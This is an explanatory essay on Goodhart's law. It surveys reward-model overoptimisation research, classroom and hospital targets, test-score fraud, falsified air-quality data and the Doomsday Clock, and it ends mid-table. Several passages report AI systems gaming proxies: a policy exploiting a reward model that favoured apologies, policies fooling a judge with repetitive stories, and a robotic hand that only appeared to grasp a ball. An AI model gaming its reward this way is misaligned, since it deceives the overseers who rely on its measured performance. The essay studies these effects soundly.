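Larger reward models were better proxies. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly, and with reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so a larger model mostly softened the later decline. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

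Independent normal errors could not have caused this decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation leads the policy to write answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed.

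Two results were less expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, improved the gold score no more than stopping training early would have, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

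Fresh labels might work better. Suppose developers divide a distance d into k equal legs and train a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of retraining. Retraining offsets losses that come from β, but cannot recover those that ordinary noise in the proxy causes from the start. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their curves without testing it, and expect it to fail if the legs between retrainings become too short.

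### Later tests on language models

Some training methods adjust a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these methods. In place of the gold score, it uses the share of comparisons won, as judged by the language model GPT-4. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a parabola in d, the shape that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the curve remains uncertain.

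Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Write D for the number of comparisons, K for the permitted KL divergence, σ for the standard deviation of the goal and p for the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If goal values are independent and normally distributed, then

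gain in goal ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pD)})

The first limit is how far the policy may move, and the second comes from the data. D comparisons involve at most 2D answers, so at most they can help somebody find the best of those 2D. The best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a factor of 500, would raise this second limit by only 37%. Ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

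To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, let it choose among up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any N. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log D explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in D explained 57%. Log D without the square root explained 99.0%, so the data can't distinguish between the two logarithmic forms for that proxy. For the larger proxies, the square root form fitted significantly better when the labels contained no noise. The slow growth persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels. But Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and have not yet tested the rule by training a policy.

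A more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy, though both experiments might suggest that it does. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied judges that compare two short stories and give a verdict in words. Some judges gave only the verdict, and others reasoned first. A gold judge of 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, provided the labels and later rated the policies. On a fixed set of stories by human authors, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But when the judges were used to train policies, those trained with verdict-only judges reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

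More training could also make a judge less useful for training a policy. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. In another run, the policy's gold rating reached 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained by a judge with no special training. The accuracy test used stories by people, while the policy's own stories changed as it learned. Raychev and colleagues offer the possible explanation that a judge can be good at judging the first kind but easy to fool with the second. They also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the problem.

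They did confirm that larger judges help. A policy of 4 billion parameters reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a verdict-only judge of the same size and 1,719 with one of 14 billion. Their results on policy size seem to differ from those of Gao and colleagues. Under a reasoning judge, a policy of 4 billion parameters peaked at around step 320 of training and one of 8 billion at around step 130, which suggests that the larger policy exploited the judge sooner. The two sets of results may not conflict, since Gao and colleagues measured distance by KL divergence rather than training steps.

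### Small worlds with a known reward

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used environments small enough that the best possible score could be calculated. This can't be done with a gold judge, because it would mean searching every possible text. There were four kinds of environment: a grid that an agent crosses to reach an exit, a grid with a cliff that the agent may fall over, a branching tree, and one in which chance determines where each action leads. In each environment they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in ten different proportions to make proxies that ranged from nearly perfect to nearly useless.

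They controlled optimisation pressure by giving the agent a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. If α is the size of the bonus, the pressure is

λ = e^(−α)

The optimisation pressure, λ, ranged from 0, where the agent acted at random, to 1, where it did whatever earned the most proxy reward. A second method, which made an action more likely the better it was for the proxy, served as a check. On the rescaled true reward, the worst possible behaviour scored 0 and the best scored 1. The size of the Goodhart effect was the highest true reward at any pressure minus the true reward at full pressure.

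The true reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, counting any drop, however small. This rate is weak evidence of how often proxies fail in practice, because engineers do not choose their proxies at random. A proxy may also have been poor even when there was no drop, because the true reward may have levelled off well short of its maximum.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. They describe the agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state. The reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces. The true reward and the proxy each correspond to a direction, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree.

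Suppose an idle cleaning robot can sweep, polish or remain idle. An hour of sweeping is really worth 2 and an hour of polishing 1, but the proxy swaps these values. The quickest way to raise the proxy is to increase both activities, with polishing growing twice as fast. The true reward rises too, reaching 1.33 when the hour is full, with 20 minutes of sweeping and 40 of polishing. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by replacing sweeping with polishing. By the time it only polishes, the proxy has risen from 1.67 to 2 and the true reward has fallen to 1. The proxy was the same throughout, but optimising it began to lower the true reward once the robot ran out of time and had to choose between the two activities.

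This suggests a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. The agent should stop as soon as

gain in proxy / change in behaviour < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector

The right-hand length is the fastest rate at which the proxy could rise. The robot's angle is about 37°, so it should stop once the rate falls below 60% of that maximum. When the hour is full, the rate drops to 32% of the maximum, and the robot stops with the true reward at its peak.

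In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but the agents gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule has to guard against every true reward within the angle θ, including many for which carrying on would have helped. If an hour of sweeping were really worth 1 and an hour of polishing 1.5, the robot would still stop at 1.33, although it could have reached 1.5 by polishing all the time. Most of the 30,400 cases had no drop to prevent, so in those cases the caution only reduced the reward. A designer who underestimates the angle may also lose the protection altogether.

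Raychev and colleagues found a similar drawback in language models. They varied the strength of the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point. The peak gold rating was 357 with the strongest penalty and 1,122 with the weakest. They might have seen a decline with a still weaker penalty or longer training, but within the range they tested, holding the policy back did more harm than over-optimisation.

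### People who mistake the measure for the goal

A trained policy responds only to its reward, but people usually know what a measure is for, and experiments can test whether they keep that purpose in mind. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, coined the term *surrogation* for managers' tendency to act as though a measure were the thing it represents. A manager who has to improve customer satisfaction, for example, may come to treat the score on a customer survey as satisfaction itself. Unlike the rat farmers of Hanoi, who gamed their measure knowing that a tail was not a dead rat, a manager who surrogates has lost sight of the difference between the measure and what it represents.

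Choi and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants acted as managers and earned pay that depended on measures of a strategic goal. Surrogation was strongest among those paid on a single measure and weaker among those paid on several measures of the same goal. They favour the psychological explanation that people faced with a hard question, such as whether a decision serves the strategy, tend to answer an easier one, such as whether it raises the score. Several measures presumably make this substitution harder because no single one can easily take the strategy's place.

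Participants still tended to maximise the measure after the experimenters removed the financial incentive, and even when doing so cost participants money, so self-interest doesn't explain why the tendency persisted.

It could, however, explain much of the result of a later test. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, recruited 80 online workers to play the manager of a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine ways of treating the water more cheaply, with larger savings bringing lower water quality. All nine met the official standard, but the workers read that poorer water could seriously affect very young, very old or sick residents. Half of the workers received a fixed sum and half a bonus equal to 20% of the savings. On the scale from 1 to 9, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus,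 a difference of about one standard deviation. Describing the city council as rigid or flexible made no significant difference.

Akinyele interprets the higher choices as surrogation. But a worker who fully understood the danger and wanted a bigger bonus would have made the same choices, so the result fits gaming just as well. The experiment compared a bonus with fixed pay, so it did not repeat the comparison between one measure and several.

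According to *Surrogation*, a paper on measurement and mental effort, showing managers a measure was enough to make them surrogate, even when their pay didn't depend on it. If that is right, publishing an index could change how people think about the goal before anyone attaches a reward to the number. Gaming may also lead to surrogation. In 2019, the accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley found that people who distorted their decisions to raise a rewarded measure came to believe more strongly that the measure drove results, possibly to justify what they had done. Letting them explain their decisions in words reduced both the distortion and the change in belief.

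Giving managers more say also seems to reduce surrogation. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers who helped to select a strategy surrogated less, although only taking part in the discussion did not seem to have the same effect. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* describes another experiment, in which surrogation fell when managers could adapt their measures as circumstances changed, particularly in fast-moving markets. Managers with that freedom could also pick measures that make them look good, so a firm that used the same measures to set pay might get a different result.

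### Artificial goals and small stakes

The gold judge makes the language model experiments possible, but it is also a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between the proxy and the gold judge, but could not measure how far the gold judge differs from the people it stands for, or how far the answers people choose differ from what they intend. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, an error that human labels would not have exposed because the labels had caused it.

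In one setting of the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of a policy began with the same line. The gold judge still rated the policy highly, though a person who read a few dozen of the stories would probably not. When a different AI judge compared stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge, it chose those from the policies trained by verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The original advantage may therefore have depended partly on which judge rated the stories.

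The main difficulty with experiments on people is the stakes. Akinyele's participants earned $2.50 for taking part and at most another $9, and no one drank the water. A real bonus could tempt managers much more strongly, but they would also have to answer for any illness, so the laboratory result could be too high or too low. The participants also chose only once, from a list of nine options, whereas the rat catchers of Hanoi had months to think of new ones.

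## What happened when schools and hospitals were given targets

Teachers and hospital managers can lose their jobs over a performance measure that usually covers only some of their duties. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* how a bonus for one duty affects the others.

### Pay for one task out of two

One example is a teacher who is responsible for basic skills, which a standardised test measures, and for higher-order thinking, which the test misses. Supporters of bonuses for good test results expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drop whatever the test left out, such as curiosity and good writing, so they preferred to pay teachers a fixed salary.

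Let t₁ be the effort the teacher puts into basic skills and t₂ the effort put into higher-order thinking. The school observes only the test result, x = t₁ + error, and pays

wage = αx + β

where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus for each point. Effort has a personal cost, C(t₁, t₂), but Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy a certain amount of work for its own sake. The teacher therefore does some of both tasks even when α is 0.

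The teacher adds effort to a task until the burden of another hour equals its reward. Teaching higher-order thinking earns no bonus, so the teacher does it only for as long as another hour is enjoyable. A higher α draws more hours into basic skills. If the two tasks use the same time and energy, those extra hours tire the teacher, who then drops the last hour of higher-order teaching because it has become a burden. The teacher can do this without being dishonest or misunderstanding what the test is for.

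For example, suppose that without a bonus a teacher spends 10 hours a week on basic skills, which are tested, and 10 on higher-order thinking, which is not. Suppose also that an hour on one task adds half as much to the burden of the other as it adds to its own. A bonus that raises basic skills to 14 hours then reduces higher-order thinking to 8, and one that raises basic skills to 18 reduces it to 6. Total work rises from 20 hours to 22 with the first bonus and 24 with the second. The school gains two hours of tested teaching for every untested hour it loses, so a small bonus helps unless an untested hour is worth more than twice as much as a tested one.

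The general formula for the best bonus, as long as the teacher still does some of both tasks, is

α = (B₁ − B₂ C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how fast each task becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much more tiring one task becomes as the teacher does more of the other. σ² is the variance of the test's error, and r is the teacher's dislike of risk. The numerator is the value of a tested hour minus the value of the untested teaching it displaces (in the example, C₁₂/C₂₂ is ½). The denominator reduces the bonus when the test is noisy, because pay then depends partly on luck and the teacher wants compensation for the risk. A more accurate test shrinks only the denominator, so the best bonus can be zero even with a perfect test of basic skills.

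C₁₂ can also be negative. If fluent readers are easier to teach to think, a bonus for reading scores will increase the teaching of both reading and thinking, even though only reading is measured.

At the opposite extreme, a worker doesn't mind which task an hour is spent on. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then leads the worker to spend all their time on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why people who hire a builder to remodel their home rarely pay extra for finishing on time, although delays can be very disruptive. Punctuality is easy to measure, unlike attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract is a fixed fee, even for a builder who does not mind risk. The argument assumes that the builder will do a decent amount of work for a fixed fee and divide it as the customer asks, so it offers little help to an employer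 whose staff would do almost nothing without a bonus. That employer might instead split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one worker with a bonus and the rest to another on a salary.

### Texas and Chicago on two tests

The model predicts that a targeted score will rise faster than whatever the target leaves out. Researchers can check this if pupils also take a test of similar skills that has no consequences for anyone.

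Texas had its own exam, in full use across the state from 1994. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results affected the evaluation, and sometimes the pay, of teachers and principals. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared these scores with the state's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Only a sample of pupils sits this national test, trained administrators rather than class teachers supervise it, and nobody's job depends on it.

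Between 1994 and 1998, reading scores among fourth-graders (aged nine or ten) in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the racial group. On the national test they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about the same as in the rest of the country. In fourth-grade maths, Texas pupils clearly improved more than the country as a whole on the national test, gaining 0.25 to 0.43 over a slightly earlier period, but their gains on the state test were larger still. In eighth-grade maths, the pattern was similar to that in reading. The gap between white and black pupils in fourth-grade reading widened slightly on the national test, to a full standard deviation in 1998, but shrank considerably on the state test, to about half that size.

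Klein and colleagues do not know what caused the discrepancy, but they consider narrow preparation plausible. Texas published the questions after each exam, and the next year's version looked very similar, so practice on old papers could raise scores without improving reading much. A defender of the state test could reply that the larger gains might reflect real learning of different material, since it covered the Texas curriculum and the national test did not. In response, Klein and colleagues ask "how different could “reading” and “math” be in Texas" from the same subjects elsewhere. Pupils may also have tried less hard on a test that did not count, but this would lower their scores every year and should not affect the gains.

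*Saturation*, where a measure reaches the end of its scale and can no longer show differences, may explain part of the shrinking racial gap. In a sample of 20 schools, 7% of pupils answered at least 95% of the state's reading questions correctly, which left the strongest pupils little room to pull ahead. But saturation also limits the gains a test can show, so without it the state test would have diverged even further from the national one.

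Those 20 schools had prompted the investigation. About 2,000 fifth-graders there took the state test in spring 1997 and, a few weeks later, three other tests, including an open-ended maths test and a multiple-choice science test from the commercial Stanford 9 series. Klein and colleagues calculated how closely the results of the different tests agreed, first for individual pupils and then for school averages.

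| Pair of measures | Correlation among pupils | Correlation among schools |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford maths and Stanford science | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State maths and Stanford maths | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| State maths and state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Subsidised school lunches and Stanford maths | −0.10 | −0.72 |
| Subsidised school lunches and state maths | −0.08 | 0.13 |

Averaging normally strengthens a correlation, because pupils' good and bad luck cancels out, but with the state test the correlation disappeared. So did the usual disadvantage of schools with many poor pupils (those receiving subsidised lunches). One possible explanation is that schools differed greatly in how much they drilled their pupils. A pupil who was better at maths than a classmate would still score higher, but a school's average would depend heavily on the drilling. The score would then still have been a fair guide to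 pupils but useless for comparing schools, which is what Texas was using it for. Twenty schools from one part of a large state cannot establish this, and Klein and colleagues warn against generalising from them.

The paper appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. As Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* pointed out, it seemed to contradict another team at the same research institute, RAND, which had praised the state's results on the national test. The conflict is smaller than it looks because the teams made different comparisons. The other team compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, and found that Texas did well, while Klein and colleagues compared two tests within Texas. A state can make respectable progress and still report gains several times larger than the real ones.

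The economist Brian Jacob published a similar comparison for Chicago in 2005. In 1996 the city began to put schools with low reading scores on probation and stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who failed a standardised test. Scores on that test rose sharply compared with both earlier trends and other large Midwestern cities, but younger pupils did no better on a low-stakes state exam. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that pupils had acquired skills specific to the test and were trying harder. Schools also placed more pupils in special education. As Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, they gave less attention to science and social studies, which did not count.

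A second test can show that gains on the first don't carry over, but it can't show how schools produced those gains, because drilling and fraud would give the same result. It also misses anything left out of both tests, including the curiosity that opponents of bonuses worried about.

### Looking for fraud in the data

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her geography pupils answers to the state's basic skills tests to improve her own performance rating. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) tried to find out how common such cheating was in Chicago, using every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on the city's main test from 1993 to 2000.

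They looked for two signs. One was a class whose scores jumped one year and then rose very little, or fell, the next. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as a block of identical correct answers across many pupils, or pupils who solved hard questions and missed easy ones. Honest classes sometimes show either sign. But if honest classes show them independently, they should seldom show both, so

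number of cheating classes ≥ N_both − N × S × A

where N is the number of classes, N_both the number showing both signs, and S and A the shares of honest classes that show each. With 10,000 classes and shares of 5%, chance alone would produce 25 classes with both signs. If 125 had both, then at least 100 had probably cheated. Jacob and Levitt could not observe the shares among honest classes, so they estimated each from classes that were only slightly above average on the other sign.

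They found cheating on at least one part of the test in 4% to 5% of classes a year, or about 200 classes. When they checked the method on imaginary classes of randomly assigned pupils, it found no cheating. Gains from real teaching also seemed to last longer. Among the tenth of classes with the largest gains in reading, those with ordinary answers kept 81% of the extra gain a year later, while those with very suspicious answers lost most of it.

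The method misses a lot of cheating. When Jacob and Levitt tested it by changing answers to six questions at random for half of a class, it caught little more than a third of the cases, and it caught almost none when they changed three questions for a quarter of the class. It would probably also miss teachers who allowed extra time or whispered hints. False accusations were rare except after very large improvements. If a superb teacher helped every pupil answer nine more questions correctly, the method would wrongly flag the class nearly 40% of the time, but only about one class in a thousand improved that much.

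Cheating increased where the policies created the most pressure. The average cheating rate on any one part of the test was 1.1%. In classes whose earlier results were one standard deviation below average, the probation policy added about 0.4 percentage points to this rate and the promotion rule added about 0.65. Neither policy made a significant difference in classes one standard deviation above average. The threat of restaffing was enough to have this effect, as the city had not restaffed any elementary school on probation. Within cheating classes, teachers were more likely to alter the answers of pupils somewhat below the middle than those of pupils in the top half. This makes sense when a school is judged by how many pupils reach a fixed standard, because altering the answers of a pupil who would pass anyway doesn't raise the count.

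Fraud nevertheless explains very little of Chicago's progress. Jacob and Levitt calculate that even if every additional cheating teacher had raised reading scores by two grades, the city's average would have risen by only a hundredth of a grade. The gap between Chicago's two exams must come mostly from legal responses, such as test preparation and greater effort on the day.

A fixed cut-off also makes it possible to look for manipulation in a single series of numbers. China's government graded 113 cities on their environment, partly by counting "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index was below 100. Promotion for local officials depended in part on such results. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automated monitors earned up to 20 points for air quality:

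points = 20 × (p − 30%) / 55%

where p was the share of blue-sky days in the year. Cities at 85% or above received all 20 points, and cities below 30% got none. Between those limits, one more blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point, whether the index fell from 101 to 99 or from 300 to 50. The cities reported their own data.

Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, reasoned that because nobody can control the exact amount of dust in the air, days just below the pollution cut-off should be about as common as days just above it. A mayor who closes factories when pollution nears the cut-off may produce extra days below it, but this should not cause a sudden break at the cut-off itself. They found such a break in about half of the cities between 2001 and 2010. It appeared only in readings for PM10, fine particles less than 10 micrometres across, which usually determined whether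 a day counted as a blue-sky day. Readings for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom affected the result, showed no break.

They also compared pairs of similar cities on days with the same weather and visibility. The discrepancies were more likely when the wind was weak and visibility was good. Weak wind lets pollution build up, which gives officials a reason to cheat, and clear air gives residents less reason to doubt a good reading.

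A break in the distribution shows that somebody probably adjusted readings near the line, but not by how much. A city that took 10% off every reading would leave no break, so the estimate of half may be too low. Independent measurements would settle the question, but Ghanem and Zhang had none for most of these cities and years. Greenstone, He and colleagues found that when automatic monitors later took over, recorded pollution went up although satellites detected no change in the air. The new monitors may have moved some of the dishonesty elsewhere. A 2025 conference paper, *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China*, presents evidence from the manipulation of company earnings that the monitors created a conflict between environmental policy and corporate governance.

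### English hospitals under "targets and terror"

In 2001 the British government began publishing a yearly star rating for each organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS). The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets into one index, with priority given to a few, such as waiting times. Managers of poorly rated organisations faced public embarrassment and might lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

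Economists already knew from Soviet factories how managers might respond to targets. Planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output, so a sensible manager never exceeded the plan by much (the ratchet effect). A uniform target pushed weak factories to improve but allowed strong ones to slip back to the target (the threshold effect). Managers also met quantity targets by neglecting quality. Bevan and Hood point out that the first two problems are hard to solve together, because a target based on each factory's record encourages the ratchet effect and a uniform target encourages the threshold effect.

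They defined gaming broadly, to include neglect of whatever the targets omitted. During the 2005 general election campaign, a voter raised one example with Tony Blair, the prime minister. General practitioners had a target to see patients within 48 hours, and many practices responded by refusing to book appointments further ahead than that. This guaranteed that nobody with an appointment waited longer than two days, but it made it harder for patients to arrange a visit for the following week.

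According to Bevan and Hood, when a hospital is reported to have met its targets, the government cannot tell which of four things has happened. The hospital may be doing well all round, it may have improved what the targets cover and neglected the rest, it may have satisfied the wording of a target while defeating its purpose, or the figures may be false. Good figures therefore prove little, but we cannot tell from this argument how often each possibility occurred.

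Comparison with Scotland helps, because it had a very similar health service and did not adopt the regime. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, calculated

effect of the regime = change in England − change in Scotland

for the share of people on the waiting list who had waited more than 6, 9 or 12 months for non-emergency treatment. Subtracting the Scottish change removes anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique. England's long waits fell relative to Scotland's. The estimates differed between published and unpublished data, but both showed a reduction, so the improvement was not just a product of how the two governments presented their statistics.

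This comparison is valid only if waits in the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel. It also measures success by the quantity the government was targeting, so the result would have looked the same if hospitals had shortened their lists at the expense of other patients. Still, waiting lists had been a chronic problem in the NHS for some 40 years. Nicholas Timmins, whose report of the 48-hour episode Bevan and Hood cite, later wrote that there was "no doubt" the approach had worked. The LSE quotes the passage in an account of Bevan's research.

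Every country in the United Kingdom wanted ambulances to reach 75% of potentially life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but only England attached serious consequences to the target, by counting the result towards star ratings. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that only England met the target; services elsewhere missed it by wide margins. The target had little influence on behaviour except in England. However, the services recorded their own response times, and the English ones had the strongest motive to record them generously, so part of the difference may lie in the records.

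### Four hours and fewer deaths

The best evidence that a heavily gamed target can do good comes from emergency departments. From 2004, English hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a figure the government later lowered to 95%. Managers who did badly could lose their jobs, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the NBER, an American economics research bureau.

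Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated how waiting times would have been distributed without the four-hour deadline, to work out how many patients it affected and by how much. Their method relies on cases crowding around a cut-off, the same kind of pattern that made Chinese air data suspicious. The deadline shifted patients who would have stayed a little over four hours to just under. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department. Doctors also gave them more treatment and admitted more of them to hospital. An admission stops the clock, so at least some of these patients were probably admitted because their four hours were nearly up.

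Deaths among patients affected by the four-hour target fell by 14%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that the death rate in the year after the visit fell from 9% to 8.7%, a reduction of only about 3%. The 14% presumably refers to a shorter period after the visit, when fewer patients have died. Because the target affected millions of patients, even the smaller reduction implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. Each additional year of life in good health cost between £20,000 and £30,000, which is about what the NHS is normally willing to pay for a treatment.

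Mortality was not part of the four-hour target, so it provides a separate check on the reported improvement, as the national test did for Texas. A nurse who recorded a departure ten minutes early would have improved the hospital's figures without keeping anybody alive. In this case, mortality also fell.

Something other than the shorter wait might have saved these patients, most obviously the extra admissions. To test this, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients who differed in how ill they were and how crowded their hospital was. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, and how much admissions rose seemed to make no difference. In an article for the economics site VoxEU, they acknowledge that this comparison is not causal evidence. If they are right, the target distorted medical decisions but saved lives mainly by shortening waits.

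The explanation for both effects, I think, lies in the kind of proxy that a waiting time is.

A long wait in an emergency department is partly a sign of poor care, but it can also harm a patient who needs treatment soon. A hospital that really shortens the wait removes one cause of harm, even if it does so to satisfy the government. Knowing last year's exam questions has no comparable effect on how well a child reads. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal mechanism depends on this distinction.

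The multitask model allows for both effects too. In the teacher example, a bonus took hours away from higher-order thinking but increased total work. Whether the pupils were better off depended on the value of each kind of teaching. Studies of gaming and studies of benefits can both be right about the same policy, because they measure different effects, the lost hours or the overall result for pupils.

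Even mortality does not measure pain or indignity, and the estimates of Gruber and colleagues cover only people who came to emergency departments. If the additional admissions took beds from patients waiting for surgery, or if managers moved staff from other wards to meet the waiting-time target, the harm would fall on people outside the comparison, to whom Bevan and Hood's warning about unmeasured performance still applies.

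The English targets later stopped producing either kind of result. The UK government's *Independent Investigation of the National Health Service in England* found that the service had not been able to keep its most important promises since 2015, including those on emergency care, surgery and cancer. Nuffield Trust's *A decade of failure to uphold NHS patients' rights to timely care* also gives 2015 as the last year in which the NHS met most of its waiting-time targets. Goodhart's law does not explain this well, because the figures still showed that patients were waiting too long. Managers did not simply ignore the targets either. The Nuffield Trust's researchers criticise a "relentless focus" on targets that hospitals had neither the money nor the capacity to meet, and argue that it distracted from investment in buildings, equipment and care outside hospitals. Targets can draw more effort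 from existing staff, but they do not provide more beds or doctors.

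## What the Doomsday Clock and other public risk indices measure

Researchers could check England's waiting times against deaths and the Texas exam against a second test, but they can't check an index of global catastrophe this way, because the catastrophe has never happened. The best known of these indices is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an American magazine, has published since 1947. Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the magazine in 1945. Midnight stands for the destruction of the world by human technology, and the hands show how close the Clock's keepers think we are to it. In January 2026 they moved the hands to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest yet (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026).

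### Who sets the hands

An artist chose the first setting. Martyl Langsdorf drew the clock for a magazine cover and put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The magazine's first editor hoped the image would "frighten men into rationality", as Atkins (2023) reports in *What is the Doomsday Clock?*

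In 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the editor Eugene Rabinowitch moved the hands to three minutes to midnight. He consulted colleagues, but he alone was responsible for every move until he died in 1973. The magazine's board of directors then took over. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* page, that board has set the clock since a reorganisation in 2008. Its members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies. They consult a separate board of sponsors, which in 2026 included eight Nobel laureates.

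The Bulletin keeps its method for setting the Doomsday Clock partly secret. When Michael Lemonick asked the magazine's editor, John Mecklin, about it for Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* in 2016, Mecklin declined to give the specifics "just because that's the policy", but said that the board uses no equation and relies on the judgement of experts. Those experts do look at figures, and a Bulletin FAQ reposted by Transcend lists the number and kinds of nuclear weapons and the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, the Bulletin's representative explained that the experts have to "set aside all nuance" and decide whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. That decision gives the direction of a move but not its size, so the number of minutes or seconds is probably the least constrained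 part of the procedure.

The Clock's most famous omission is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came as close to nuclear war as they ever have. The hands had stood at seven minutes to midnight since 1960 and did not move. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Inverse that this was because the Clock's keeper at the time "was one guy". After the crisis, the two governments installed a direct telephone line and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and in 1963 the Bulletin moved the hands back to 12 minutes. Someone who saw only the settings would conclude that the early 1960s were calm and became calmer.

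Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* defends the omission of short crises on the ground that the Clock does not track day-to-day threats. This defence has some merit, since a thirteen-day crisis will be over before a magazine can print a new cover, and an indicator of slower changes, such as those in arsenals and treaties, could still be useful. But a nuclear war could start during a crisis that short, so a measure that excludes crises misses much of the danger.

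In 2007 the board widened the Clock's remit to include climate change and developments in the life sciences and other technologies. The 1980 statement had already blamed "crises of resources" and a trend towards irrationality as well as the arms race, but the Bulletin says that 2007 was the first time it considered climate change when setting the hands.

### From seventeen minutes to eighty-five seconds

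Esquire Singapore's interviewee praised the Clock for being simple and blunt. The Bulletin has moved the hands 27 times, eight of them away from midnight. The furthest setting from midnight came in 1991, at the end of the Cold War. The table shows the settings since then, with the main reasons the Bulletin gave. Settings up to 2023 are from 24/7 Wall St. (2023).

| Year | Time to midnight | Change in seconds | Main reasons given |
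|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 17 minutes | +420 | Deep cuts in US and Soviet arsenals |
| 1995 | 14 minutes | −180 | Russian false alarm, poorly secured weapons sites |
| 1998 | 9 minutes | −300 | Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests |
| 2002 | 7 minutes | −120 | Fear of nuclear terrorism, US rejection of treaties |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | −120 | North Korean test, climate change |
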